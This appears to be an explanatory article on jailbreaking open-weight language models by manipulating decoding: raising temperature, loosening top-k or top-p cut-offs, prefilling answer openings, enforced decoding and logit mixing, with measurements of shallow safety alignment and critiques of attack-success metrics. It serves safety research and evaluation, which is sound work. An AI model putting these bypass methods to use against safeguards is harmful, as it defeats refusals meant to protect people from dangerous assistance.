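# Decoding manipulation and logit-steering attacks on open-weight language models

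## How a model picks its next word, and what changes when the attacker runs it

Decoding manipulation and logit steering are attacks that try to get language models to answer requests they would normally refuse. They work mainly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. The model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word, and a separate program, the sampler, chooses one. A decoding attack changes the sampling step, whereas an ordinary jailbreak rewords the request and fine-tuning retrains the weights. The attacker may alter the sampler's settings, fix the first words of the answer, force the sampler to choose words the model ranked low, or mix in probabilities from other models.

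An attacker who can manipulate a model's decoding can often fine-tune the model as well. The practical importance of these attacks therefore depends on their marginal risk, meaning the harm they enable beyond what other available methods already allow.

### From scores to a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a request and the answer so far, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the version that includes a temperature T:

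p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The sampler picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for the longer text. Writing x for the request and y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × P(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

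Nothing in this loop removes a token once the sampler has chosen it. Every later prediction takes it as given.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse mathematics questions, and a user asks for 17 × 24. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the response can start with only four tokens. "Sorry" and "I" begin refusals (as in "I can't help with mathematics"), while "The" and "408" begin answers. The logits below are invented.

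| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 6 | 88.1% | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| I | 5 | 11.9% | 26.4% | 33.3% |
| The | 2 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| 408 | 1 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

At T = 1 the model opens with an answer 1.8% of the time. Raising T to 2 increases that to 11.9%, and lowering T to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.03%. Temperature scales the gaps between the tokens' logits but doesn't change their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so "Sorry" is about 55 times as likely as "The" at T = 1 and about 7 times as likely at T = 2.

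Logit steering changes the same ratio. Adding d to one token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by exp(d / T). An attacker who adds 4 to the logit of "The" makes it as likely as "Sorry" at any temperature.

Samplers differ in how they use the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model that refuses mathematics would open with "Sorry" every time. Lowering T towards zero has the same effect. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 and T = 1, the example model can open only with "Sorry" (73.1%) or "I" (26.9%), so it cannot open with an answer. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95 that set is again the two refusal tokens, but with p = 0.99 it also includes "The".

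These methods exist to improve text quality. Working with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. They blamed the incoherence on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together get too much probability. They proposed top-p sampling to cut off this tail, and refusals played no part in the design. An attacker who loosens the setting enough to let an answer token through also lets in tokens that belong to no sensible answer.

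### What a refusal is

To build a chat model, developers first train a base model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the question about 17 × 24, it might write "408" or ten more exam questions. Further training then produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Much of this training uses human preferences between answers, and developers often add examples of requests the model should refuse.

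Safety training often teaches a model to give high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request, according to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). In the worked example, training has raised the probabilities of "Sorry" and "I" far above those of "The" and "408", but it has not removed the model's ability to multiply. It also cannot bring the probability of "408" to exactly zero, because the softmax uses exp(z), which is positive for any finite logit. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the unreliable tail to the same property.

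A refusal is therefore a sequence with high probability under the product above, and producing it depends on the sampler picking likely tokens. Once the answer opens with "The", the model is predicting what follows "The" in reply to a question about 17 × 24, and a refusal may no longer be the likely continuation. How often the model returns to a refusal depends on how many tokens of the answer safety training affects. In many models it affects only the first few, which is called shallow alignment.

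### Who controls the sampler

On a hosted chat service, the provider runs the model. The user types a request and receives text, but cannot control the temperature, the cut-offs or the start of the answer. The provider can also put filters around the model. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call such filters system-level defences, as distinct from model-level defences, which alter the model itself, for example through safety training.

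Programming interfaces give developers more control, and many let them set temperature and top-p. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set both to zero for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to get repeatable results. For Google's PaLM-2 they kept the looser default settings after noticing that these made harmful completions more likely. Some interfaces have also let developers write the opening of the answer, called a prefill, which the model then continues.

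Providers can withdraw these options. Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not support prefill, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a third-party software framework. A user's forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces an error message to the same effect. Under the policy in *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic has since also stopped new accounts using several recent models from editing the context around the model's recorded reasoning between turns. The stated purpose is to prevent distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), so the policy shows that a provider can control its interface, but it is not evidence of a defence against jailbreaks.

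No provider can withdraw options from someone running a local copy. Ollama, a widely used program for running models on one's own machine, has a documented default temperature of 0.8. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used Ollama to set the temperature, top-k, top-p, repetition penalty and random seed, all ordinary options. A local user can also replace the sampler with code that inspects and changes the probabilities at every step. Struppek and colleagues point out that whoever runs the model can disable its input and output filters, so these offer little protection and the remaining defense is the safety training in the weights.

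### What each attack requires

Researchers usually classify all decoding attacks as "white-box", meaning that they require access to the model's internals. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this when it sorts 17 jailbreak methods into six categories. Only the parameter-based category, which contains a single method, leaves the original question unaltered. Some decoding attacks need less access than the white-box label implies. An attacker who only changes the temperature doesn't need to see the weights or logits, and could use any interface that exposes the setting.

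| Attack | What the attacker changes | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-k or top-p | The settings, repeated tries, and a way to pick out a successful answer |
| Prefill | The opening tokens of the answer | Permission to write the start of the answer |
| Enforced decoding | Chosen tokens partway through the answer | The model's ranking of next tokens, and the power to overrule the sampler |
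| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | The probabilities during generation | The target's full output probabilities, plus a small safe model and a small unsafe one |
| Emulated disalignment | The probabilities during generation | The full output probabilities of a base model and its aligned version |

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking steers a large aligned model with the difference between two small ones. Emulated disalignment samples from a base model after pushing its probabilities away from those of the aligned version. Both methods combine the models' values for each token, so the models must share a vocabulary, with token ID 408, for example, referring to the same token in each. Models from the same family often do. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that matching up different vocabularies could relax this requirement, and that the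 attack could extend to hosted models that reveal some of their logits, but they did not test it on a closed model.

Zhao and colleagues also compare how much computation each approach needs. They estimate that optimising a prompt by gradient takes roughly a thousand forward passes (runs of the network that produce predictions) and a hundred backward passes (runs that work out how to change its inputs or weights, which take more computation). Searching over sampling settings takes about ten forward passes and weak-to-strong jailbreaking takes one, and neither needs backward passes. These counts cover only the attack on the target, not the earlier fine-tuning of the small unsafe model used in their strongest version.

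### How researchers count successes

The standard result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the output as a success for the attacker. With n requests and up to K answers to each, Nguyen and colleagues write the common form as

ASR = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ J(q_i, y_it) = 1 for some t ≤ K ]

where J is the judge's verdict on answer y_it to request q_i, and the bracket equals 1 if any answer passes. K matters a good deal. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, one try succeeds 1% of the time and at least one of 90 succeeds about 60% of the time. Chu and colleagues, for instance, generated 50 answers per question for the attack on sampling settings and counted the question as lost if any of them succeeded, whereas they judged a single answer for each candidate prompt in the other attacks. The definition in *HarmBench* assumes greedy decoding,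 which makes tests repeatable but leaves out whatever a model does when its sampler has a choice. On that definition the mathematics-refusing model never fails.

The verdict can come from several kinds of judge. Keyword matching is the cheapest: an answer succeeds if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, whether or not it says anything useful. A judge model is a second language model, or a smaller trained classifier, that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer complies. Harm scores replace the yes or no with a scale. Zhao and colleagues used two, the reversed output of a model trained on human preferences and a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a judge model rate how specific and how convincing an answer is, rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compute

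score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The choice of judge can settle the result. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time by a judge model following the StrongREJECT criteria. Good judges do exist, though they still make errors: when Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers, the best agreed with people 92.3% of the time.

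Five sets of requests recur in the experiments on decoding attacks:

- AdvBench, introduced by Zou and colleagues, has a list of harmful instructions that they count as 500 and later papers as 520. It contains many near-duplicates, including 24 versions of one request.
- MaliciousInstruct has 100 questions covering ten malicious intentions, such as fraud, theft and defamation. Souly and colleagues object that at least one of its questions is something GPT-4 readily answers.
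- HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine text with an image, and reserves 410 of them for final testing.
- StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories. Its makers chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders can check the answers.
- ClearHarm has 179 requests, mostly about weapons, that serve only offensive purposes. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, built it because other sets include requests that a developer might reasonably allow, and they report that many jailbreaks which look effective elsewhere do much less well on it.

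## Measurements of where in an answer refusal is decided

If safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, a safe model and an unsafe one should assign different probabilities to the first few tokens and largely similar probabilities to the rest. Researchers can check this by giving both models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities, which doesn't require attacking either model.

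### Measuring the difference at each position

The standard measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. With x for the request and y_<t for the answer up to but not including token t, the divergence at position t is

D_t = Σ_v P(v | x, y_<t) × log [ P(v | x, y_<t) / Q(v | x, y_<t) ]

P is the safe model's distribution, Q is the unsafe model's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_t is zero when the two distributions match. It grows most when the safe model assigns high probability to tokens that have very low probability under the unsafe model.

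A typical study starts with a set of harmful requests and prewritten harmful answers. The researchers feed both models a request and the first t − 1 tokens of its answer, compute D_t, add the next token of the written answer and repeat. They then average D_t at each position over hundreds of examples. Both models read the same prefix, so any difference comes from their weights.

At T = 1, the model that refuses mathematics gave "Sorry", "I", "The" and "408" probabilities of 71.8%, 26.4%, 1.3% and 0.5%. If its base model gave them 5%, 10%, 45% and 40%, the divergence at the first token would be about 2.1 (using natural logarithms), nearly all of it from "Sorry". If the first token were fixed as "The" and only two continuations were possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% in the aligned model and 85% and 15% in the base model, the divergence at the second token would be about 0.009.

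### Results on Llama 2 and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues compared Meta's aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy that they had fine-tuned until it answered over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence between the two models was high at the first tokens and fell as the answer went on. The pattern was the same when they added an adversarial prompt. The models also shared more than half of their ten highest-ranked tokens, and this overlap grew with the length of the answer. An attacker therefore often needs only to reorder tokens that the aligned model already ranks near the top. But the overlap rate doesn't show which tokens the models share, and some may be punctuation or common words that have little to do with compliance.

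The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat diverged more from the unsafe 7B model than the safe 7B model did, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as better resistance to harmful requests. The comparison can't establish this because the unsafe model was fine-tuned from the safe 7B model. A 13B model would probably have differed from it more regardless of safety training. An unsafe 13B model would have made a fairer comparison.

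In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They used 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, paired with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. For both models, the aligned and base versions' next-token probabilities diverged much more over the first few tokens of an answer than later. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

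Those first tokens were also very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 50 requests from AdvBench and found that every refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat started with the token "I".

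Qi and colleagues then tested whether such an opening is enough to make a model refuse. They used base models, which had no safety training, and fixed a refusal phrase as the start of each answer without changing the weights. A GPT-4 judge scored each output for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. With no fixed opening, the base Llama model produced harmful outputs 68.6% of the time. Five different refusal openings lowered that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the base Gemma model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The most effective opening for both models was "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining on ordinary text was enough for these models to continue a refusal once it had begun.

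The reverse experiment fixed the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the aligned model continue:

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the increase comes with the first five tokens, and the rate hardly changes after 20. It levels off well below 100%, perhaps partly because the judging rule was strict. Even the base model reached only 68.6% under that rule. Some of the remaining outputs may also be late refusals, which would mean that safety training had some effect beyond the start of the answer.

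Fine-tuning that removes safety also affects the first few tokens of an answer most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, those tokens had the largest gradients (which determine how training changes the weights), and their probabilities changed most. Harmful outputs rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

### Why training changes the opening most

People who write refusals for training data put them at the start of the answer. As Qi and colleagues point out, it would be unnatural to write an example that begins to comply and then refuses, so the model gets almost no training in refusing partway through an answer. The later stage of training, which rewards good answers, doesn't correct this because it scores answers the model itself generates. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, harmful openings rarely occur, so training rarely penalizes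 them.

Gu and colleagues add that this stage usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A common form of the objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model from which this stage started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term covers whole answers, and it equals the sum of the expected divergences at each position. Every position that training changes adds to the cost. Changing the opening earns most of the available reward, because the model can already complete a refusal from there, and further changes cost more and gain little.

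However, the expected divergences in that sum are taken over answers the model itself generates. If the model almost never starts a harmful answer, the penalty barely applies to the tokens that would follow such a start. The lack of training examples therefore probably better explains why harmful continuations survive, while the penalty explains why the rest of a refusal stays close to what the starting model would have written.

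*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives the pattern from the training gradients. In ordinary training, the gradient that raises the logit of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once an answer has begun "Sorry, I can't help with", the base model might give "mathematics" a probability of 0.95, so 1 − p is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that if p stays close to 1 after some position, training by imitation or on preferences between answers leaves the later probabilities near those of the base model.

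Their measurements support a weaker version of this. Using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, they found that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token a sharply higher probability after the first few positions. But the paper acknowledges that this probability settled at around 0.5, not near 1. At 0.5 the training signal is still half its maximum, so on these models the mechanism can weaken later learning but not stop it.

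### From the measurements to the attacks

The chance of getting an answer to a forbidden question is roughly a product:

P(answer) = P(answer opening) × P(answer continues | answer opening)

The model that refuses mathematics begins to answer 1.8% of the time. If it completes 90% of the answers it begins, it answers 1.6% of requests. An attacker who fixes the opening so that the model always begins to answer would raise that to 90% without changing its weights. Under shallow alignment, the probability that the model completes an answer it has begun stays close to that of the base model, so an attacker who gets past the opening has removed most of the protection.

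Qi and colleagues use this reasoning to explain several known attacks. A prefill supplies the opening directly. An adversarial suffix is a string that an algorithm adds to the request, usually to make an affirmative opening likely. Repeated sampling at different settings gives the attacker many chances to draw a first token that doesn't begin a refusal. Zhao and colleagues designed weak-to-strong jailbreaking from their own measurements. The two small models' predictions differ less and less as the answer grows, so the large model writes the rest with little steering.

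Enforced decoding fits less well with the view that refusal is decided in the opening of an answer, because it also overrides the sampler partway through. If only the opening mattered, these later interventions would add little to the attack's success. Where they do add to it, safety training has probably affected later tokens too.

### Newer models and models that reason first

The early measurements come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, but later work finds the same decline in some newer ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones for Llama 3.1 8B. *A2D* (2025) adapts the measurement to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, and reports that their alignment also weakens in later steps.

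Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, with an identical copy that also received a safety instruction. Over 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the two copies' predictions peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. Certain tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and formatting marks, had divergences well above the average for their position, so the early peak depends partly on which tokens appear there. The experiment measures where an instruction changes the model's predictions, which may differ from where safety training changed them.

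Some recent training methods produce other patterns. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before committing to an answer. Its divergence from an unaligned version is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low throughout responses to general ones. Both papers measure their own methods, and high divergence alone does not make a model hard to attack. They still show that the early peak results from how developers train a model and can be avoided.

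Reasoning models complicate the question because they write a chain of thought before the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. Compliance varied much less among answers that shared a chain of thought than among answers that shared only a prompt, so on many prompts the model's reasoning affected whether it refused.

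To find where in the reasoning the choice between refusal and compliance was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains of thought after each sentence and had the model complete each fragment ten times. They used 32 prompts for which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome usually settled within the first few sentences, often after one. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistent refusal or consistent compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually. Both results apply only to the selected prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused many of the others regardless of its reasoning.

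*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found a change much later, near the end of the model's reasoning. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate how likely it is to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned models showed little or no drop. The probe was trained on the final tokens of other texts, so its estimates in the middle of the reasoning are less certain. The team also switched off a small set of attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and attack success fell below 10%. This is stronger evidence that something near the end of the reasoning suppressed refusals.

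### What position can show about cause

A divergence between aligned and base models that falls with position fits the shallow-alignment account, but it also has more ordinary explanations. Any two competent models tend to agree more as a text goes on, because a longer prefix leaves fewer sensible continuations. Qi and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had already seen aligned and base models converge in this way on text unrelated to safety. Aligned models also differ from base models in style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned one did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so some of the measured divergence is unrelated to refusal.

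A low average divergence can also hide an important difference. Suppose an aligned model has a 1% chance of switching to a refusal at each token of a harmful answer, and the base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence at each position is only about 0.04, but over 100 tokens the aligned model switches to a refusal 63% of the time and the base model 1%.

Experiments that change the text or the probabilities give better evidence of cause. The refusal openings tested by Qi and colleagues show that a few tokens are enough to make a base model refuse. Harmful openings show that the first tokens also matter in an aligned model, though these openings both remove the refusal and supply harmful text to continue. Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of the tokens favoured by the base model, which cut the success rate of a four-token prefill on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because they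 did this at every position after the prefill, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the later tokens. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to return to refusal after a harmful opening, which raised the divergence at later tokens and made several attacks less successful.

A refusal can still be reversed after its first few tokens. Lyu and colleagues could turn Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT towards harmful answers well after a refusal had begun, with success rates above 75%. A model can also return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs that the model has detected harmful content grow stronger as the answer continues, and reinserting the marker that opens the model's turn can bring the refusal back.

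## Experiments that change only the sampling settings

In the simplest decoding attack, an attacker changes the sampler's ordinary settings (temperature, top-k or top-p), asks the same question many times and keeps any output that isn't a refusal.

### How a setting turns a refusal into an answer

Suppose the model that refuses mathematics has only three possible openings: a refusal with a logit of 6, an answer with a logit of 2, and anything else with a logit of 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1, so the model begins an answer 1.8% of the time. At T = 2 they are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the figure rises to 11.4%. If the model finishes every answer it begins, and q is its chance of answering on one try, the chance of at least one answer in N independent tries is

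1 − (1 − q)^N

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer on one try | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| Chance of at least one answer in 50 tries | 60% | 99.8% |
| Tries needed for at least an even chance | 39 | 6 |

Even at T = 1, where the temperature leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a patient attacker will probably get an answer.

Top-k with k = 2 always keeps both the refusal and the answer, however unlikely the answer is, whereas top-p keeps the answer only if the refusal's probability is below p. A higher temperature can therefore undo the protection that top-p gives. At T = 1 the refusal has a probability of 98.0%, so p = 0.9 removes the answer and no number of tries will produce it. At T = 2 the refusal has only 84.4%, so the sampler must include the answer to reach 90%, and the model then answers 11.9% of the time. These figures assume that the sampler applies the temperature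 before the cut-off.

The formula holds for a single request, but it can mislead when q is an average over many requests, because a model may answer some of them often and others never.

### The attack on Llama 2

Huang and colleagues introduced this attack in 2023, and Zhao and colleagues re-ran it on two sizes of Llama 2 for comparison with their own method. They tried 20 temperatures, none above 1, along with 20 values of top-p and nine of top-k. For each request, and separately for each of the three settings, they kept the output that the attacker's scoring function rated highest. They judged success by keyword matching. These are the results on AdvBench:

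| Model | Setting varied | Success rate | Harm score | GPT-4 rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | None | 1.3% | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| | Temperature | 94.0% | 2.54 | 2.43 |
| | Top-k | 95.9% | 2.60 | 2.64 |
| | Top-p | 94.8% | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | None | 0.2% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| | Temperature | 80.3% | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| | Top-k | 61.9% | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| | Top-p | 61.3% | 1.19 | 1.23 |

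The harm score has no natural maximum, so it is best compared with the unattacked models' scores. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking scored 3.85 and 3.90 on the same two models.

The low harm scores suggest that many of the successes contained little harmful material. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the outputs from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), which allows a rough check. If the ratings were whole numbers, an average of 1.13 means that at most 13% of the rated outputs scored above 1. Yet the keyword rule counted 61.9% of the outputs in that row as successes. Most of these were probably refusals or near-refusals whose wording was not on the list of refusal phrases. By similar arithmetic, at most 19% of the 70B model's rated outputs in the temperature test could have scored 5, and at most 36% of the 13B model's.

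Choosing the best output for each request also raises the success rate. If 20 settings each succeed on a random 10% of requests, at least one of them will succeed on 88% of requests. Twenty identical settings would give the same result, because the gain comes from having 20 tries. To isolate the effect of the settings, a study would need to compare them with 20 samples at one ordinary setting. Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison, and they ran their unattacked models at a temperature of 0.1, close to greedy decoding. All the temperatures they tried were 1 or lower, so none flattened the model's probabilities. Repeated sampling may therefore explain much of the measured effect.

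Picking the best of 20 samples also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a keyword list wrongly counts 5% of refusals as successes, 64% of requests will produce at least one false success in 20 tries. The best-of-20 rate is still relevant to an attacker who can make 20 attempts and recognise a good answer. However, estimating it requires a judge that reads the content, and it doesn't measure how often the model answers at a given setting.

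The attack may also depend on the absence of a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. Zhao and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues reported no successes when the system prompt was present. They did not retest this and ran their own comparison without one. The report is plausible because, if a safety instruction raised the refusal's logit from 6 to 12 in the mathematics example, the chance of an answer at T = 1 would drop to about 0.005% per try and 0.2% over 50 tries. Such an instruction would help a hosted service that controls its own system prompt, but someone running the model locally can delete it.

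### Searching for an unlikely answer

Random sampling may take a very long time to find an answer that the model gives only rarely. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, search for such answers directly. They define the *jailbreak oracle problem* as follows: given a model M, a prompt p, a sampler D and a judge J, is there an answer r for which

Pr_D(r | M, p) ≥ τ(|r|) and J(p, r) = 1 ?

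Here |r| is the answer's length in tokens, and J equals 1 if the judge counts the answer as a jailbreak. Any particular answer becomes less probable with each added token, so a fixed threshold would exclude nearly all long answers. Lin and colleagues use one that changes with length:

τ(n) = ε × L_n

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer, estimated from the model's responses to harmless prompts. In most of the experiments ε is 0.0001, so a harmful answer qualifies if it is at least 1/10,000 as likely as an ordinary answer of the same length.

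The paper equates this value with jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, which is wrong for a single answer. If an ordinary 100-token answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁴, and an answer at that threshold would almost never appear. Many different harmful answers could together be fairly common, but the search only establishes that a qualifying answer exists. It doesn't add up the answers' probabilities, so it doesn't measure how often users would see one.

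The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. With ten choices per token, even a 20-token answer has 10²⁰ possible versions, too many to check. The search program, BOA, therefore works in two stages:

1. It samples ten answers in the normal way and stops if the judge accepts one that meets the threshold.
2. Otherwise it explores the tree, starting with the partial answers that look most promising. To rate a partial answer, it generates several continuations and averages the judge's scores for them. Near the start of an answer it picks among the allowed tokens at random, since refusals dominate the likely ones, and later it follows the model's own probabilities. It drops any branch that falls below the threshold.

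Partial answers that look like refusals move to the back of the queue but stay in the search, because models sometimes refuse and then comply.

Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 128 harmful requests, with a limit of ten minutes per request. At the default sampling settings, BOA found jailbreaks for 95.3% of requests on Vicuna 7B, an older chat model, compared with 91.4% for random sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The rates were 24.2% and 11.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 7.0% and 3.9% on Llama 2 7B. BOA's rate on Llama 2 7B is far below the success rates in the re-run on larger Llama 2 models. The studies used different requests and settings, so they aren't directly comparable, but the keyword judge in the re-run probably accounts for part of the gap.

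The sampler mattered much more than the search method. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for over 90% of requests with top-k sampling at each of three values of k between 5 and 20, compared with 24.2% under the default top-p setting. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the cut-offs. When a model strongly favours refusing, top-p may leave only refusal tokens, whereas top-k keeps k tokens whatever their probabilities. They conclude that top-p tests how strongly safety training concentrates probability on refusals, while top-k tests whether paths other than refusal remain.

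The mathematics example supports this explanation, since p = 0.9 removes the answer at T = 1 and k = 2 keeps it. But BOA also searches for unlikely tokens near the start, so a rate above 90% doesn't mean that an ordinary user of top-k sampling would usually get a harmful answer.

For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B at the default setting but found one at every alternative setting. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the default, an idea they credit to Huang and colleagues. The evidence for this is weak, because a strict top-p cut-off would produce the same pattern even in a model whose training never involved that cut-off. The search at the default setting also timed out on 69.5% of requests to this model, so it may have missed jailbreaks for some of the 30.

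The judge also adds uncertainty. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, the research team chose the judge model that produced the highest discovery rate, 70%, over a larger one that produced 52.6%, but did not show that the extra discoveries were real. A search that stops when the judge accepts an answer will also tend to find answers that the judge accepts by mistake.

### Refusal at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often refusals persist under ordinary sampling at higher temperatures, while testing a defence that checks the greedy answer first. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse. They recorded each model's greedy answer, then drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. Three classifier models voted on whether each output was a refusal, and a separate test excluded incoherent text. The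 vote matched the human majority on 45 of the 50 outputs that people also labelled.

At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of samples kept the refusal that the model had given under greedy decoding. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is not a refusal. The next table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
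|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Temperature matters in every model, but for Qwen2.5-7B more than half of the effect at T = 2 already appears at T = 1. The failures also cluster on certain prompts. About 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples at T = 1 failed to keep a refusal. If every prompt carried the same risk, ten samples per prompt would produce at least one failure on 43% of prompts, but the actual figure was 17.2%. Many refusals are evidently stable, so applying the calculation from the mathematics example to a whole set of requests would overstate an attacker's success.

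A non-refusal is not necessarily harmful. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and a model can engage with a harmful request without giving useful help. For the refused prompts that the datasets label as harmful, Howard and colleagues report that 4.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples were coherent non-refusals at T = 1 and 6.2% at T = 2.

The wording of refusals changed much more. Over the same temperature range, refusals with a stock opening fell from 72.5% of samples to 47.3%, while other kinds of refusal became more common. A judge that checked only for stock openings would have counted over half of the samples at T = 2 as successful attacks. This makes keyword matching especially unreliable for measuring attacks that raise the temperature.

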